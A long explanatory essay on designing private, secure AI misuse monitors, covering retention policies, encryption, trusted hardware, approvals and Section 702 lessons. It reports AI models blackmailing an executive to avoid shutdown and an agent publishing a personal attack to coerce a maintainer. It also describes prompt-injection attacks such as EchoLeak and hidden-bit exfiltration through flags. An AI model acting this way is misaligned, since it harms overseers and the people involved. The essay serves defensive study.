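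The return to full zero retention on Fable is temporary. It covers eligible customers' own internal applications, and Anthropic describes it as a transition to EFS and can withdraw it. Support for EFS on Microsoft's Foundry platform is still to come. On Anthropic's own platform, EFS covers requests through the Messages API, the main way customers' software connects to Claude, but does not automatically cover uploaded files, batch job results or sessions of Anthropic's managed agents, according to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026).

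OpenAI's default is closer to Anthropic's than the argument in August suggested. Under its current data rules for developers, OpenAI logs API use to monitor for abuse. The logs can contain prompts and replies, and OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days, or longer if required by law or reasonably needed to protect its services or other people. Customers must apply for an exception to get zero retention, which they can now combine with Private Safety Processing if they set up their own storage and meet further technical requirements. That rollout began in September.

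After written notice, OpenAI may also withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular models and apply Private Retention or Safety Retention instead. Under Private Retention, it keeps encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, which people review only if the law requires it. Under Safety Retention, which it reserves for investigating or preventing severe risks, its staff may read content that its classifiers have flagged. A customer choosing OpenAI to avoid a retention rule should read those clauses first.

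The table compares the four arrangements a business is most likely to meet. It combines the companies' own documents with reporting by Metz, Exame and Help Net Security.

| | Anthropic's default | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, all options on | OpenAI's ZDR with Private Safety Processing | OpenAI's Private Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the data sits | With Anthropic, or with Amazon or Google if bought through them | The customer's own cloud account | Storage the customer controls | OpenAI's infrastructure |
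| Who holds the keys | The provider, though eligible customers can add their own | The customer | The customer controls the encrypted storage | The customer, if it works as OpenAI's August preview described |
| What software reads it | Anthropic's safety systems | Anthropic's safety systems, run by the cloud company on Amazon Bedrock and Google-managed services | OpenAI's safety systems | OpenAI's safety systems |
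| Who sees a flag | Anthropic | The customer; Anthropic gets an alert without the text | The customer; OpenAI gets the category and severity | OpenAI gets a limited signal |
| When a human may look | Approved Anthropic reviewers, for example after a flag | The customer's staff investigate; Anthropic's and the cloud company's staff cannot read the text | The customer's staff investigate; OpenAI's staff see only what the customer shares | Only when the law requires it |
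| Main exceptions | Flagged data and legal duties can extend the 30 days | Some features fall outside it | OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse for manual review | The same images, and legally required review |

Two of these entries are less settled than they look. OpenAI said in its preview that customers would control the keys to anything stored on its infrastructure and that its staff would have no copy. But its current rules allow human review of Private Retention logs when the law requires it. If only the customer had the keys, OpenAI would need the customer's help to carry out that review, so a buyer should ask how it would work.

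The other concerns what the customer's own staff can see under EFS. A flag produces a Safety Case, a report that lists the type of harm, the status of the case and the ID numbers of the flagged transcripts, but no prompts or replies. Abdullahi writes in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that the customer's security team then reviews the transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. Exame, citing the product's documentation, reports that the customer's staff cannot directly read the stored safety data, which is in a protected format. Both could be true if the team looks up the ID numbers in logs the firm keeps separately. Without such logs, a firm might get an alert that it could not investigate. If it starts keeping them, it has another store of data to include in its exposure calculation.

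Who gets the flags matters most when the customer is the wrongdoer. If the invented firm's head of security were using Claude to plan a break-in at a competitor, a flag sent only to the firm's security team would warn the culprit. Anthropic's September announcement described flags going straight to customers. By November, Jon Turow, who runs safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, told Metz that the company would also get an alert, but without access to the related data. This partly fixes the problem because Anthropic can ask questions or cut the customer off, though it would have to act on an alert it could not check.

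Splitting the data among customers may also make some attacks harder to see. In its case against the three Chinese companies, Anthropic described 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which stood out because it could compare them. A monitor confined to one customer's store cannot compare its text with another customer's, so the provider has to rely on alerts and metadata. Anthropic relied mostly on metadata to detect the fraudulent accounts, which suggests that losing the ability to compare text is tolerable, at least for attacks of that kind.

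But when each customer holds its own data, a thief who breaks into one store gets only that customer's records. A court that wants those records also has to go to that customer, whereas a single order to OpenAI preserved the deleted chats of a great many people. I expect a large bank would be better off holding its own data, but a small firm with one overworked administrator might not be.

### What customer-managed keys can do

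Customer-managed keys are encryption keys that the customer controls and can withdraw, which makes the stored data unreadable. They usually work like this:

1. The monitoring system creates a fresh key for a batch of records and encrypts the records with it.
2. It sends that key to the customer's key service, which encrypts the key itself using a master key that never leaves the service.
3. The system stores the encrypted records beside the encrypted key and erases the readable copies of both.
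4. When the monitor needs the records, it asks the key service to unlock their key. The service checks the customer's rules, logs the request and either agrees or refuses.

If the customer tells the service to refuse every request, all 15 million records become unreadable at once, and nobody has to find and delete each copy. Someone who steals the disks gets nothing useful. The log in step 4 also gives the customer a record of access that the provider did not write. A monitor that normally unlocks a day's records at a time would stand out in that log if it unlocked a month's.

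Anyone who takes over the monitor can also get the customer-managed keys, because the monitor needs them to do its job and the intruder's request would be a valid one from an approved program. In the formula, the keys reduce the share readable to zero for a thief with the disks, but it stays at 1 for a thief with the monitor's account. Withdrawing the keys doesn't erase text that somebody has already copied, and it also stops the monitoring. A customer with something to hide could withdraw the keys to avoid being monitored, although the provider would presumably notice its scans failing.

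This kind of encryption also doesn't protect records while the monitor is reading them. A program can't search encrypted text in any ordinary way, so the key service decrypts the records, and they are in the computer's memory as plain text during that time. An administrator with full control of that computer could copy them.

### Hiding data from the machine's owner

A trusted execution environment is a hardware-protected area that hides data from the machine's owner and can prove which code it runs. The processor encrypts the area's memory and blocks other software, including the operating system, from reading it. The proof is called remote attestation. When the area starts, the hardware calculates a fingerprint of the software loaded into it and signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip or certified. A remote user can check the signature and compare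 the fingerprint with that of the software they expected.

Apple applied these ideas to AI in Private Cloud Compute, which it announced in 2024 for requests too demanding for an iPhone to handle. The phone gets attestations from Apple's servers and compares each fingerprint with a public log of approved software. Apple cannot quietly edit the log, and outside researchers can download and inspect the software releases it lists. If the fingerprint is in the log, the phone encrypts the request so that only those servers can open it. The server answers the request and then deletes it. Apple left out the tools that administrators normally use to log in to a running machine, so its engineers have no ordinary way to look inside.

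Meta's Private Processing, announced in 2025, does something similar for AI features in WhatsApp such as summaries of unread messages. The phone proves that it is running genuine WhatsApp without revealing whose phone it is. It sends the request through another company's relay, which hides the phone's internet address from Meta. Before sending any messages, the phone checks the server's fingerprint against a ledger kept by a third party. The relay makes it hard for a corrupt insider to steer one person's messages to a rigged server, because the insider can't tell which request is whose.

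Both systems forget each request after answering it, but a monitor that looks for patterns over a month has to store records. The way to protect those records is to combine attestation with customer-managed keys. The monitor starts inside a protected area and sends its attestation to the customer's key service, which releases the keys only if the fingerprint matches a version of the monitor that the customer has approved. The monitor then reads the records, sends out its flags and erases its memory. A thief who stole the monitor's password couldn't get the keys, because a password can't produce the right fingerprint. Large cloud companies already sell key services that can check attestations.

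OpenAI's Private Inference runs the model itself on this type of hardware. *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026) reports that it is the second half of a package, after Private Safety Processing, and that only a small group of companies has it, with no date for a wider launch.

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that showed how much this protection depends on who has physical access to the machine. In Battering RAM, a team from KU Leuven and British universities bypassed the protections on Intel and AMD servers by putting a device that cost about $50 between the processor and its memory. In WireTap, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue recorded the traffic between an Intel processor and its memory. The processor always encrypted the same data at the same address in the same way, so they could match repeated patterns and recover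 the secret key that signs attestations. TEE.fail extended this kind of attack to newer memory and newer Intel and AMD protections, using equipment that cost under $1,000.

The stolen signing key is the worst of these results. Whoever has it can make an ordinary computer pass as a protected one running approved software, and a customer's key service would then give it the keys. The attacker needs physical access to a server, which rules out most hackers but not the owner of the building, whom this hardware is supposed to shut out. Intel and AMD don't promise that their products will stop attacks of this kind.

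Protected hardware can still help a business a lot, because reading the records would require someone to physically tamper with the servers, not just an administrator with a password. If the AI company writes the monitor and a separate cloud company owns the servers, abuse would probably require people at both companies. But the invented firm could not prove anything to its staff by running protected hardware in its own basement, because it controls physical access to that hardware.

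Everyday operation also causes problems. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, by Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, lists software updates, incidents and appeals among the open problems. Every update to the monitor changes its fingerprint, so someone at the customer has to approve the new version. If they approve each one without looking, attestation proves only that the monitor is running the latest version the provider sent.

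### What the company's software can still read

All these arrangements are designed to keep people from seeing the records. Critics can fairly object that a company's software still reads everything, even if its employees can't, and that the company controls what that software does.

The objection is correct, but it matters less for a chatbot than for email. An AI company's software has to read a prompt to answer it, and customers accept this when they send one. A monitor also retains information from the prompts and uses it for a second purpose. But at the invented firm, no model was reading the staff's emails before the monitor was introduced.

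Preventing people from reading the data is also valuable, even if software can still read all of it. Under EFS or Private Safety Processing, an employee of the AI company who wanted to read an ex-partner's conversations would have no interface for doing so. This removes the main kind of abuse described in the NSA's letter.

Limiting the size of a monitor's signal protects what people wrote much better than it protects the people themselves, because the provider can still change what the monitor looks for. Suppose a monitor may report only one of 16 categories and one of four levels of severity. That allows 64 possible signals, or six bits of information, which is far too little to carry an email. But reporting whether someone is organising a union takes only one bit. If the provider added a seventeenth category for this, or quietly widened an old one, a spy would learn exactly what they wanted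 to know while every prompt stayed private.

Attestation can help here only if the fingerprint includes the monitor's instructions. Many systems load a model first and then give it instructions as ordinary text, so a fingerprint of the model alone would be the same whether the monitor was instructed to look for bioweapons or unions. A customer should therefore ask for the instructions and the list of categories to be part of what it approves. Under EFS, the cloud company runs the safeguards on Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service, and the data never leaves that company's environment. This makes it harder for anyone at Anthropic to look at the data, but it gives less protection against a change in what the monitor looks for if the cloud company runs whatever detector Anthropic supplies.

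The Next Web observed in August that nobody outside the company could yet test OpenAI's claim to trace patterns without its staff reading anything. Gogia told CBINEWS that such designs are entirely feasible and that the hard part is verifying them. A provider can make verification easier by publishing its code and letting customers check what is running, as Apple does for its servers.

None of this protects employees from their employer. The "customer" in these designs is the business, so managers who monitor their staff could satisfy every row of the table and still search for union organisers. The encryption would benefit staff only if someone the managers cannot overrule, such as a works council or an outside trustee, held one of the keys.

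## Setting the monitor's permissions

The monitor has to read the records as plain text, whoever holds the keys, and the people it watches wrote that text. A language model receives its instructions and the material it is checking as one stream of words, and it can't always tell them apart. Prompt injection exploits this by planting instructions in text that an AI will read. The employee who is leaking the invented firm's client list could add a line to each email telling any automated reader to score the email as harmless. A model might obey that line, even though a person who noticed it would call security.

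The leaker wants to go unnoticed. Someone with a grudge might want a colleague flagged. A competitor can reach the monitor by emailing anyone at the firm, and might want it to send out other people's records.

The underlying problem is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler, a program that turns source code into working software, on a computer shared by many customers. The compiler had permission to write in a system folder that held both its usage statistics and the billing records. Customers could choose where the compiler saved its debugging output, and when one of them gave the name of the billing file, the compiler overwrote it. The customer didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it had no way to check whose permission it was using. A confused deputy is a program tricked in this way into using its authority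 for someone else. A monitor that opens the chief executive's mailbox every day could be tricked similarly by an employee who can't open the mailbox but can write to the monitor.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using the emails and files they can open. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes a flaw that let an outsider steal some of that material by sending an employee an ordinary-looking email that contained instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked about something sensitive, Copilot could pull in the attacker's email along with the firm's own material and write an answer that sent private details to the attacker's server. The employee didn't have to click on anything. The attack got past a filter meant to catch planted instructions and two more safeguards meant to stop data from leaving.

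Researchers at Aim Security built a working version of the attack in January 2025 and told Microsoft, which fixed the flaw on its own servers in May. The details became public in June. Customers had nothing to install, and Microsoft reported no known attacks on them. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). That paper also describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw that affected ChatGPT's research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. The stolen data would have left from the AI service's own machines, so the victim's employer might have seen no trace of it. ShadowLeak was fixed in early August 2025, also with no known victims.

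The two cases are evidence that the attack works on major products, not that criminals were using it. But a monitor is easier to reach than Copilot was, because it reads every email. Copilot read the attacker's email only if an employee's question led it to retrieve it.

### Closing the way out

Both attacks needed access to private data, text from an untrusted source and a way to send data out. The programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. If any of the three is missing, the theft fails. An assistant without access to private data has nothing to leak. One that reads private files and strangers' emails but can't send anything out may give its user a bad answer, but only the user will see it.

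A monitor's job is to read private data, and it also has to read untrusted text, since the emails it most needs to read are the ones wrongdoers write. But it loses very little without a channel to the outside, because it only has to pass flags to a reviewer. An office assistant would be much less useful without one, because people want it to send emails and fetch web pages.

The general principle is least privilege, which means giving a person or program only the access its present task needs. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, includes it among eight rules for designing secure systems. Another rule, separation of privilege, is the basis of what security teams now call separation of duties, which means splitting a sensitive action so that no single person or program can complete it alone. The paper gives the example of a bank's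 safe-deposit box, which needs two keys.

Read-only access is the easiest restriction to start with. A monitor needs to open records but never to edit, move or delete them, and without those permissions a fooled or stolen monitor can't destroy or plant evidence. Read-only access doesn't protect privacy, because the staff are worried about their records being read.

The operator should then remove the outbound channel by running the model on machines that can reach only the record store and the queue of flags. The restriction has to cover the reviewer's screen too. In EchoLeak, Copilot only wrote an answer, and the employee's software made the outside request while displaying it, so a monitor's output should appear as plain text that triggers nothing. If a vendor runs the monitor, the restriction has to be on the vendor's machines, where the firm's own security tools can't check it.

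The next step is to restrict the monitor to a fixed output format. A model that writes free text can copy private details into it, and injected text can make it do so. If the model can only choose one of 16 categories and one of four severity levels, each flag can carry only six bits. The program around the model should attach the record's ID number. If the model could choose the ID from the day's 500,000 records, each flag could carry about 19 more bits (log₂ 500,000 ≈ 18.9), and someone who could see the flags could slowly piece together a hidden message. The drawback of a fixed format is that a reviewer who gets only a category and a severity will have to open more records to find out what happened.

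None of these permissions stops the leaker from planting text that persuades the monitor not to raise a flag. The monitor can still answer "harmless", since the fixed format allows that answer and it doesn't need an outbound channel. The operator can limit the damage by having the model judge each employee's records separately, so that a planted line can distort only the score of the person whose mailbox it is in. Cross-session analysis weakens this protection because the model reads text from many people together when it compares accounts.

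### Separating the reader from the actor

If the monitoring system can also suspend accounts or open investigations, the model that reads the records should not have those powers. A person, or a separate program that never reads the records, can act on the model's fixed-format flags. An attacker who fools the model then gets a false flag rather than a locked account, and someone can still question the flag.

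*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that applies this separation to general-purpose assistants, which are harder to protect. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model reads the untrusted text but has no tools, and can only return values for the plan to use, such as a date or an address. Ordinary software then runs the plan, tracks where each value came from, and blocks any step that would send data somewhere the rules don't allow.

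CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a set of office-style tests with planted attacks, while an undefended system completed 84%. That loss is fairly small, and it should be smaller for a monitor because a monitor follows the same plan every day. CaMeL controls what an assistant does with untrusted text, but it doesn't ensure that the assistant understands the text correctly. A planted line can still make the second model return the wrong date or call a leak harmless.

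Defences that rely on the model detecting the attack have done much worse. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. A filter is still worth having against low-effort attacks, but the operator should set the permissions assuming that some attacks will get through.

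Another approach is to show the model less of the text. Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, 2026) deployed AI agents to check the identity of people applying for consumer credit. An earlier stage extracted the required fields from each document, cut down the personal details and passed only those fields to the model. This reduced the danger but didn't remove it, because an attacker could still hide malicious text in a field. The system settled about four in five cases on the same day, whereas manual processing had taken several days.

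That result comes from the people who built the system, and a credit application is much easier to reduce to fields than an email. A monitor checking for leaked client lists could work from the client names, recipients and attachments in each message, but one checking for harassment needs the actual words.

### Credentials that expire

AI agents often get too much access because nobody has a convenient way to give them less. At the lender, Guda and colleagues found that the identity system could not limit an account to one agent's task, so the agents ran on accounts with far more permission than they needed. Access reviews then revealed permissions that no one could justify. Many organisations would struggle to carry out such a review. FedScoop cites a US defence agency's bulletin reporting that 44% of organisations surveyed had little or no view of what their AI agents were doing.

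It is better to give the monitor a credential that covers one case and soon expires. When the hypothetical firm's monitor checks an employee, it could get a ten-minute credential for that employee's records. If the firm stores 30 days of records, that credential gives access to 1,500 of them, while a permanent credential for the whole store gives access to 15 million. The tokens stolen from Drift were closer to the permanent kind.

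Putting a case number on each pass also makes the logs more useful. Guda and colleagues logged their agents' actions, but an internal audit found that nobody could match those actions to the resulting decisions.

A program still has to issue the passes, and whoever controls that program can access everything. It should therefore be small, and it should contain no language model so that prompt injection cannot affect it.

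Rate limits slow down a thief who steals a valid credential. Suppose the firm's monitor reads 500,000 records a day and the store releases at most 600,000 a day to the monitor's account. If the monitor kept working, a thief using its credential could copy only 100,000 records a day and would need 150 days to copy 15 million. Since the firm deletes records after 30 days, most of them would be deleted before the thief could copy them. A thief who copied more each day would make the monitor fall behind, which someone should notice. The limit does little against an intruder inside the monitor, who sees each day's new records as they arrive.

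A tight rate limit also restricts what the monitor can do. If it reread the whole month's records every night to look for patterns, it would need to read 15 million records a day, and a limit that high would be useless. The monitor can avoid this by keeping a running list for each employee, such as a list of the clients whose details they have sent out.

Auditors need similar limits, because they have to see some of the records to check the monitor's work, which makes them insiders too. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) point out that giving auditors technical material such as logs improves audits but raises the security risk. Their options include tiered access, a clean room (a closed environment for viewing sensitive material), and access with limits on time and rate.

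At the invented firm, an auditor might get ten working days and 200 flagged records a day, which the software picks at random. The total of 2,000 records is enough for a good estimate of how often the flags are wrong, but is only about 0.013% of the store. Random selection also prevents the auditor from looking up a neighbour. An auditor investigating a specific complaint would have to request particular records, and should go through the same approvals as anyone else. The managers who run the monitor should not be able to set the auditor's limits alone, because they could hide almost anything by setting the limits low enough.

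### A written reason for each wide search

The monitor's daily scan applies the same questions to everyone, whereas in a wide search someone picks a name or subject and looks for it across all the records at once. The FBI has spent years trying to control searches like this.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let US agencies collect, without individual warrants, the messages of foreigners abroad, including those exchanged with Americans. The law lapsed on 12 June 2026 and Congress is still arguing about renewal, but collection continues under a one-year certification that a court approved in March, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The FBI receives a small part of the collection (about 3% of targets in 2025), and its staff can search that part for an American's name, phone number or email address.

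Each search is supposed to be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence, but many have not met that standard. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) lists improper searches for members of Congress, people arrested during the 2020 protests, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

The FBI took three attempts to design its requirement that staff give a written reason for a search. In 2019, it let staff pick a ready-made reason from a menu. The court that oversees the programme doubted that a menu choice counted as a statement of facts, so from autumn 2021 staff had to type a reason before they could see the results. Some found ways to open the results without typing anything. Since September 2023, staff have had to type the reason before the search will run.

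These yearly counts come from the Inspector General and from the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) of the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

| Year to the end of November | FBI searches for Americans | New rules during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | None of the main ones |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | Staff must opt in to search this data; a lawyer approves batches of 100 or more searches; typed reasons replace the menu |
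| 2022 | 119,383 | Senior approval for searches about politicians and the media, and a lawyer's for religious groups |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Staff type the reason before searching; a lawyer approves every batch |
| 2024 | 5,518 | A lawyer approves every search for an American, except in emergencies; the Justice Department audits them all |
| 2025 | 7,413 | None of the main ones |

The FBI's count of searches fell by more than 99% between 2021 and 2025, and changes in counting explain only a little of that drop. The FBI now counts each distinct search term once, however many times staff use it. Under the older method, it reported up to 3.4 million searches in 2021 and about 200,000 in 2022, according to Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*. That is a 94% drop, close to the 96% drop over the same period in the table's figures, which leave out duplicates. The change in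 method matters more for the next drop Just Security describes, from about 200,000 to 57,094, because more than half of it comes from switching methods.

The 2021 figure was also unusually high. Most of that year's increase came from batch jobs, which run many searches at once, in a single investigation of foreign hackers. The FBI counts every search in a batch as a search for an American if any one of them is. But the fall from the 2020 figure is still 99%.

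The biggest cause of the fall in searches was probably a change of default. Until mid-2021, a search across several FBI databases included the Section 702 data unless the user excluded it, so staff often searched it without meaning to. After the FBI made exclusion the default, the number of searches fell sharply within months, and the court saw no other apparent explanation. The new setting followed the principle Saltzer and Schroeder had called fail-safe defaults, under which people start with no access and have to ask for it. Much of the fall therefore came from ending accidental searches, so it is weak evidence that staff had become more careful.

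The numbers kept falling after that. *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, an official summary, reports a 94% drop from 2022 to 2025, a comparison that starts after the new default and uses one counting method. The later rules may plausibly explain the drop, but nobody had formally analysed the reasons when the Inspector General reported. Despite the overall drop, the count rose by 34% in 2025, which ODNI calls a slight increase. The total can also hide changes in who staff search for. *Congress Should Be in No Rush To Renew FISA's Section 702* (Tuccille, 2026) quotes a claim that searches involving American journalists and political and religious organisations rose sharply in 2025.

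The last two counts are incomplete as well, so Just Security is right that the true totals are unknown. In August 2024, Justice Department lawyers learned of a filter in the FBI's main search system that let staff choose someone who had been in contact with a target and read that person's messages. The system didn't treat this as a search, so it kept no record and required neither a reason nor approval. The FBI switched the filter off in early 2025 and later restored it with the usual checks. The lawyers thought most of these searches would have met the legal standard, since each one narrowed a search that staff had already made, but they had no records to check.

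Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of complete mediation requires the system to check every access, whichever route it takes. An operator should list every feature that can bring up a particular person's records, including filters, saved reports and plain-English questions to the model, and apply the rules for searches to all of them.

There is better evidence that the searches themselves improved. Of the searches that government lawyers reviewed, the share that did not meet the legal standard fell from about 9.4% in 2021 to 3.1% in 2022. In the year from April 2024, it was 0.7% (68 of roughly 9,089), and 37 of those 68 were typing errors. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General believes that having to type a reason helped by making people think first, but so many rules changed at once that it did not try to measure the effect of each. The evidence is clearest for batch approval. Reviewers found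 tens of thousands of improper searches in batches between 2019 and 2021, but only two after September 2023, when every batch began to need a lawyer's approval.

These rules may also have deterred people from running searches they should have run. Several officials worried that the FBI could miss threats, and some staff called the penalties "FISA jail". None of the people who ran searches told the Inspector General that they had held back themselves, though they had heard of colleagues who did.

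For the invented firm, the FBI's experience suggests that a search should cover one case by default, and that anyone widening it should have to type a reason first. An auditor could also compare the reason with the search and see, for example, that "checking for leaks" does not explain a search for the word "union".

### Two approvals for full records

Opening an employee's full records, rather than just the message the monitor flagged, should require two approvals. Suppose each approver wrongly approves 5% of improper requests. If their mistakes are independent, both will approve 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of improper requests, or 1 in 400. If they always make the same mistakes, the second approval adds nothing, and both will approve 5%, or 1 in 20.

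Most real pairs fall somewhere between. If p is each approver's error rate and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both wrongly approve is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p = 0.05 and ρ = 0.5, the chance that both approvers err is about 2.6%, roughly ten times the figure for independent approvers. The second approver catches only half as many of the first one's mistakes as an independent approver would.

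Two copies of one model may make errors with a correlation close to 1, because they share training and blind spots. The same prompt injection could also work on both, and the person who wants access writes the request they read. A person and a model, or two people from different departments, would probably make a better pair of approvers. Neither should see the other's answer before giving their own.

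Requiring two approvals also blocks more legitimate requests. If each approver wrongly refuses 5% of legitimate requests, and their mistakes are independent, 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of those requests will fail. The firm's monitor raises 2,500 flags a day, so two five-minute approvals for every flag would take more than 400 hours of work a day. If reviewers ask for full records in 1% of cases, the approvals would take about four hours a day in total.

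The software has to enforce the approvals. The FBI's system asks staff to enter the approver's name and the date, but it doesn't check that the approval was given. In the year from April 2024, reviewers found 49 searches that met the legal standard but had no lawyer's approval. Another seven searches concerned the media and also needed the Deputy Director's approval. The lawyer who approved them didn't remind the user of this, and the user went ahead without marking them as sensitive in the system. At the invented firm, the two approvals could themselves release the short-lived credential, so the records couldn't be opened without both.

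An approver who never refuses is a weak check, and the FBI can't show how often its approvers refuse the most sensitive requests because it kept no record of refusals. A former Deputy Director remembered turning down several, and another witness thought the number was two or three. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General recommended keeping a record. The FBI objected that this would take additional resources without protecting anyone's privacy, and the Inspector General replied that a spreadsheet would be enough. An operator that doesn't record refusals can't know whether its error rate is 5% or 50%. It could find out by occasionally sending approvers a request they should refuse.

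The choice of approver matters too, because two managers who report to the same boss may both give in to the same pressure. Just Security argues that a judge should approve searches for Americans, and that the old objection that this would overwhelm the courts is weaker now that the FBI reports only a few thousand such searches a year. A private firm has no judge to ask, but it could require one of the two approvals to come from a works council or an outside lawyer whom management can't overrule.

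Emergencies, such as a message suggesting that someone is about to be hurt, need an exception to prior approval. The FBI lets staff search before getting approval if a life may be at risk. Between March 2022 and May 2025, it recorded three emergency batch jobs without prior approval, compared with 243 approved ones. If the exception is as rare at the invented firm, an independent reviewer can check every use of it the next day.

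## Deciding what the monitor may do with what it finds

Because wrongdoing is rare, most of the records that reviewers open will belong to innocent people, even with two careful approvers. This limits what an operator can fairly do based on a flag.

### Why most flags are false

Suppose the invented firm's monitor looks at each employee's records once a month and decides whether to flag that person. It catches 80% of wrongdoers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, so it flags four of the five wrongdoers and about 100 of the 9,995 other employees. Reviewers therefore open the records of about 25 innocent people for each real case, and only about 4% of the people flagged have done anything wrong.

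Before the monitor runs, the odds that any one employee is a wrongdoer are about 1 to 2,000. A flag multiplies those odds by the catch rate divided by the false-alarm rate, which is 0.8 ÷ 0.01 = 80, so they rise to 80 to 2,000, or 1 to 25. The flag is real evidence, but the initial odds were so low that the person is still probably innocent. If 500 of the staff were wrongdoers, the same monitor would produce 400 true flags and 95 false ones.

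Catching more wrongdoers would barely help. A monitor that caught all five would still flag 100 innocent people, or 20 for each real case. Reducing false alarms would help much more. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the monitor would produce four true flags and about ten false ones. But the easiest way to lower that rate is to raise the score needed for a flag, which makes the monitor miss more wrongdoers.

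The false alarms also add up over time. If they fall on employees at random each month, about 1,100 innocent people will get at least one flag in a year (9,995 × (1 − 0.99¹²) ≈ 1,135). If they fall on the same people every month, perhaps because those people work in compliance and write about bribery all day, 100 people stay under suspicion for as long as they work there.

Some commercial products look for signs that are far more common than wrongdoing. Christl found that Forcepoint offered to assess whether employees were in financial distress or planning to leave, and that several systems are marketed as learning how people usually behave and flagging anything unusual. Suppose 1,000 of the invented firm's staff are looking for another job, including all five wrongdoers. Checking for that sign would flag all five, along with 995 innocent people. Christl warns that flawed assessments like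 these can lead to arbitrary suspicion and discipline.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how rare the incidents a monitor looks for can be. After learning that its models had broken into outside companies' systems during security tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious, which is one incident for every 2.3 million transcripts Claude reviewed. The first scan looked only for internet access, so the 9.2 million transcripts it picked out were not false accusations. Anthropic had good reason to search so widely, because an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had overlooked the batch containing the fourth incident.

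At odds of 1 to 25, a flag justifies a closer look, and reviewers can start by opening only the message that contributed most to each score. That would expose 100 records from the 100 innocent employees, whereas opening a full month of records for each of them would expose 150,000.

### A model that used a secret as leverage

The monitor has already read those records, so the operator also has to consider what the model itself might do with them. In June 2025, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, by Lynch, Wright and colleagues, which tested 16 models from several companies in invented workplaces. In its best-known test, the model played Alex, an AI that oversaw a fictional company's email, a job much like a monitor's. Its instructions gave it the goal of advancing American industrial competitiveness.

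The model learned from the emails that the company was changing direction in a way that conflicted with this goal, that an executive named Kyle planned to shut it down that afternoon, and that Kyle was having an affair. The model could send emails, and in most runs the leading models threatened to expose the affair unless Kyle cancelled the shutdown. VentureBeat reports blackmail rates of 65% to 96% for leading companies' models when they faced both the conflict and the threat of replacement. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 96%, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%. The behaviour almost disappeared without the conflict or the threat. Telling the models not to use personal information as leverage lowered the rate, but some still did it.

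Critics called the set-up contrived, and Anthropic partly agreed. The company said it had limited the models' choices to push them towards certain actions (Fortune, 2025). A member of its alignment team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the exercise was to have "visceral" results to describe to policymakers (quoted in Willison, 2026).

The models may also have been acting out a role. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues conclude in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) that Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on how AIs behave in fiction. In a related test, the model behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. But suspecting a test seems to have made blackmail less likely. In the 2025 experiment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle in about 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and about 7% of those where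 it wrote that it was being tested.

These objections are good reasons not to treat 96% as a forecast for a working monitor. But nobody had told the models to blackmail anyone, and a monitor that reads 500,000 records a day will eventually find evidence of an affair and a plan to replace the monitor. An outsider who knew about the experiment could also email in whatever parts of the scenario were missing.

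In at least one real case, an AI agent has tried to coerce someone. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that after a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected an autonomous agent's code change, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reconsider. That agent wasn't a monitor, and a monitor with access to his employer's email would have had much more to threaten him with.

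### What later training changed

Anthropic has since made this behaviour much rarer in its own models. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in an average of 22% of runs across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime). They first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI turning down similar temptations, which only reduced the rate to 15%. When they used examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

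The researchers also trained the model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. Although the AI is never tempted itself in these conversations, this training matched the best result from the direct approach with about one twenty-eighth as much text. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, mixed with stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with such methods, scored 0% on the original tests.

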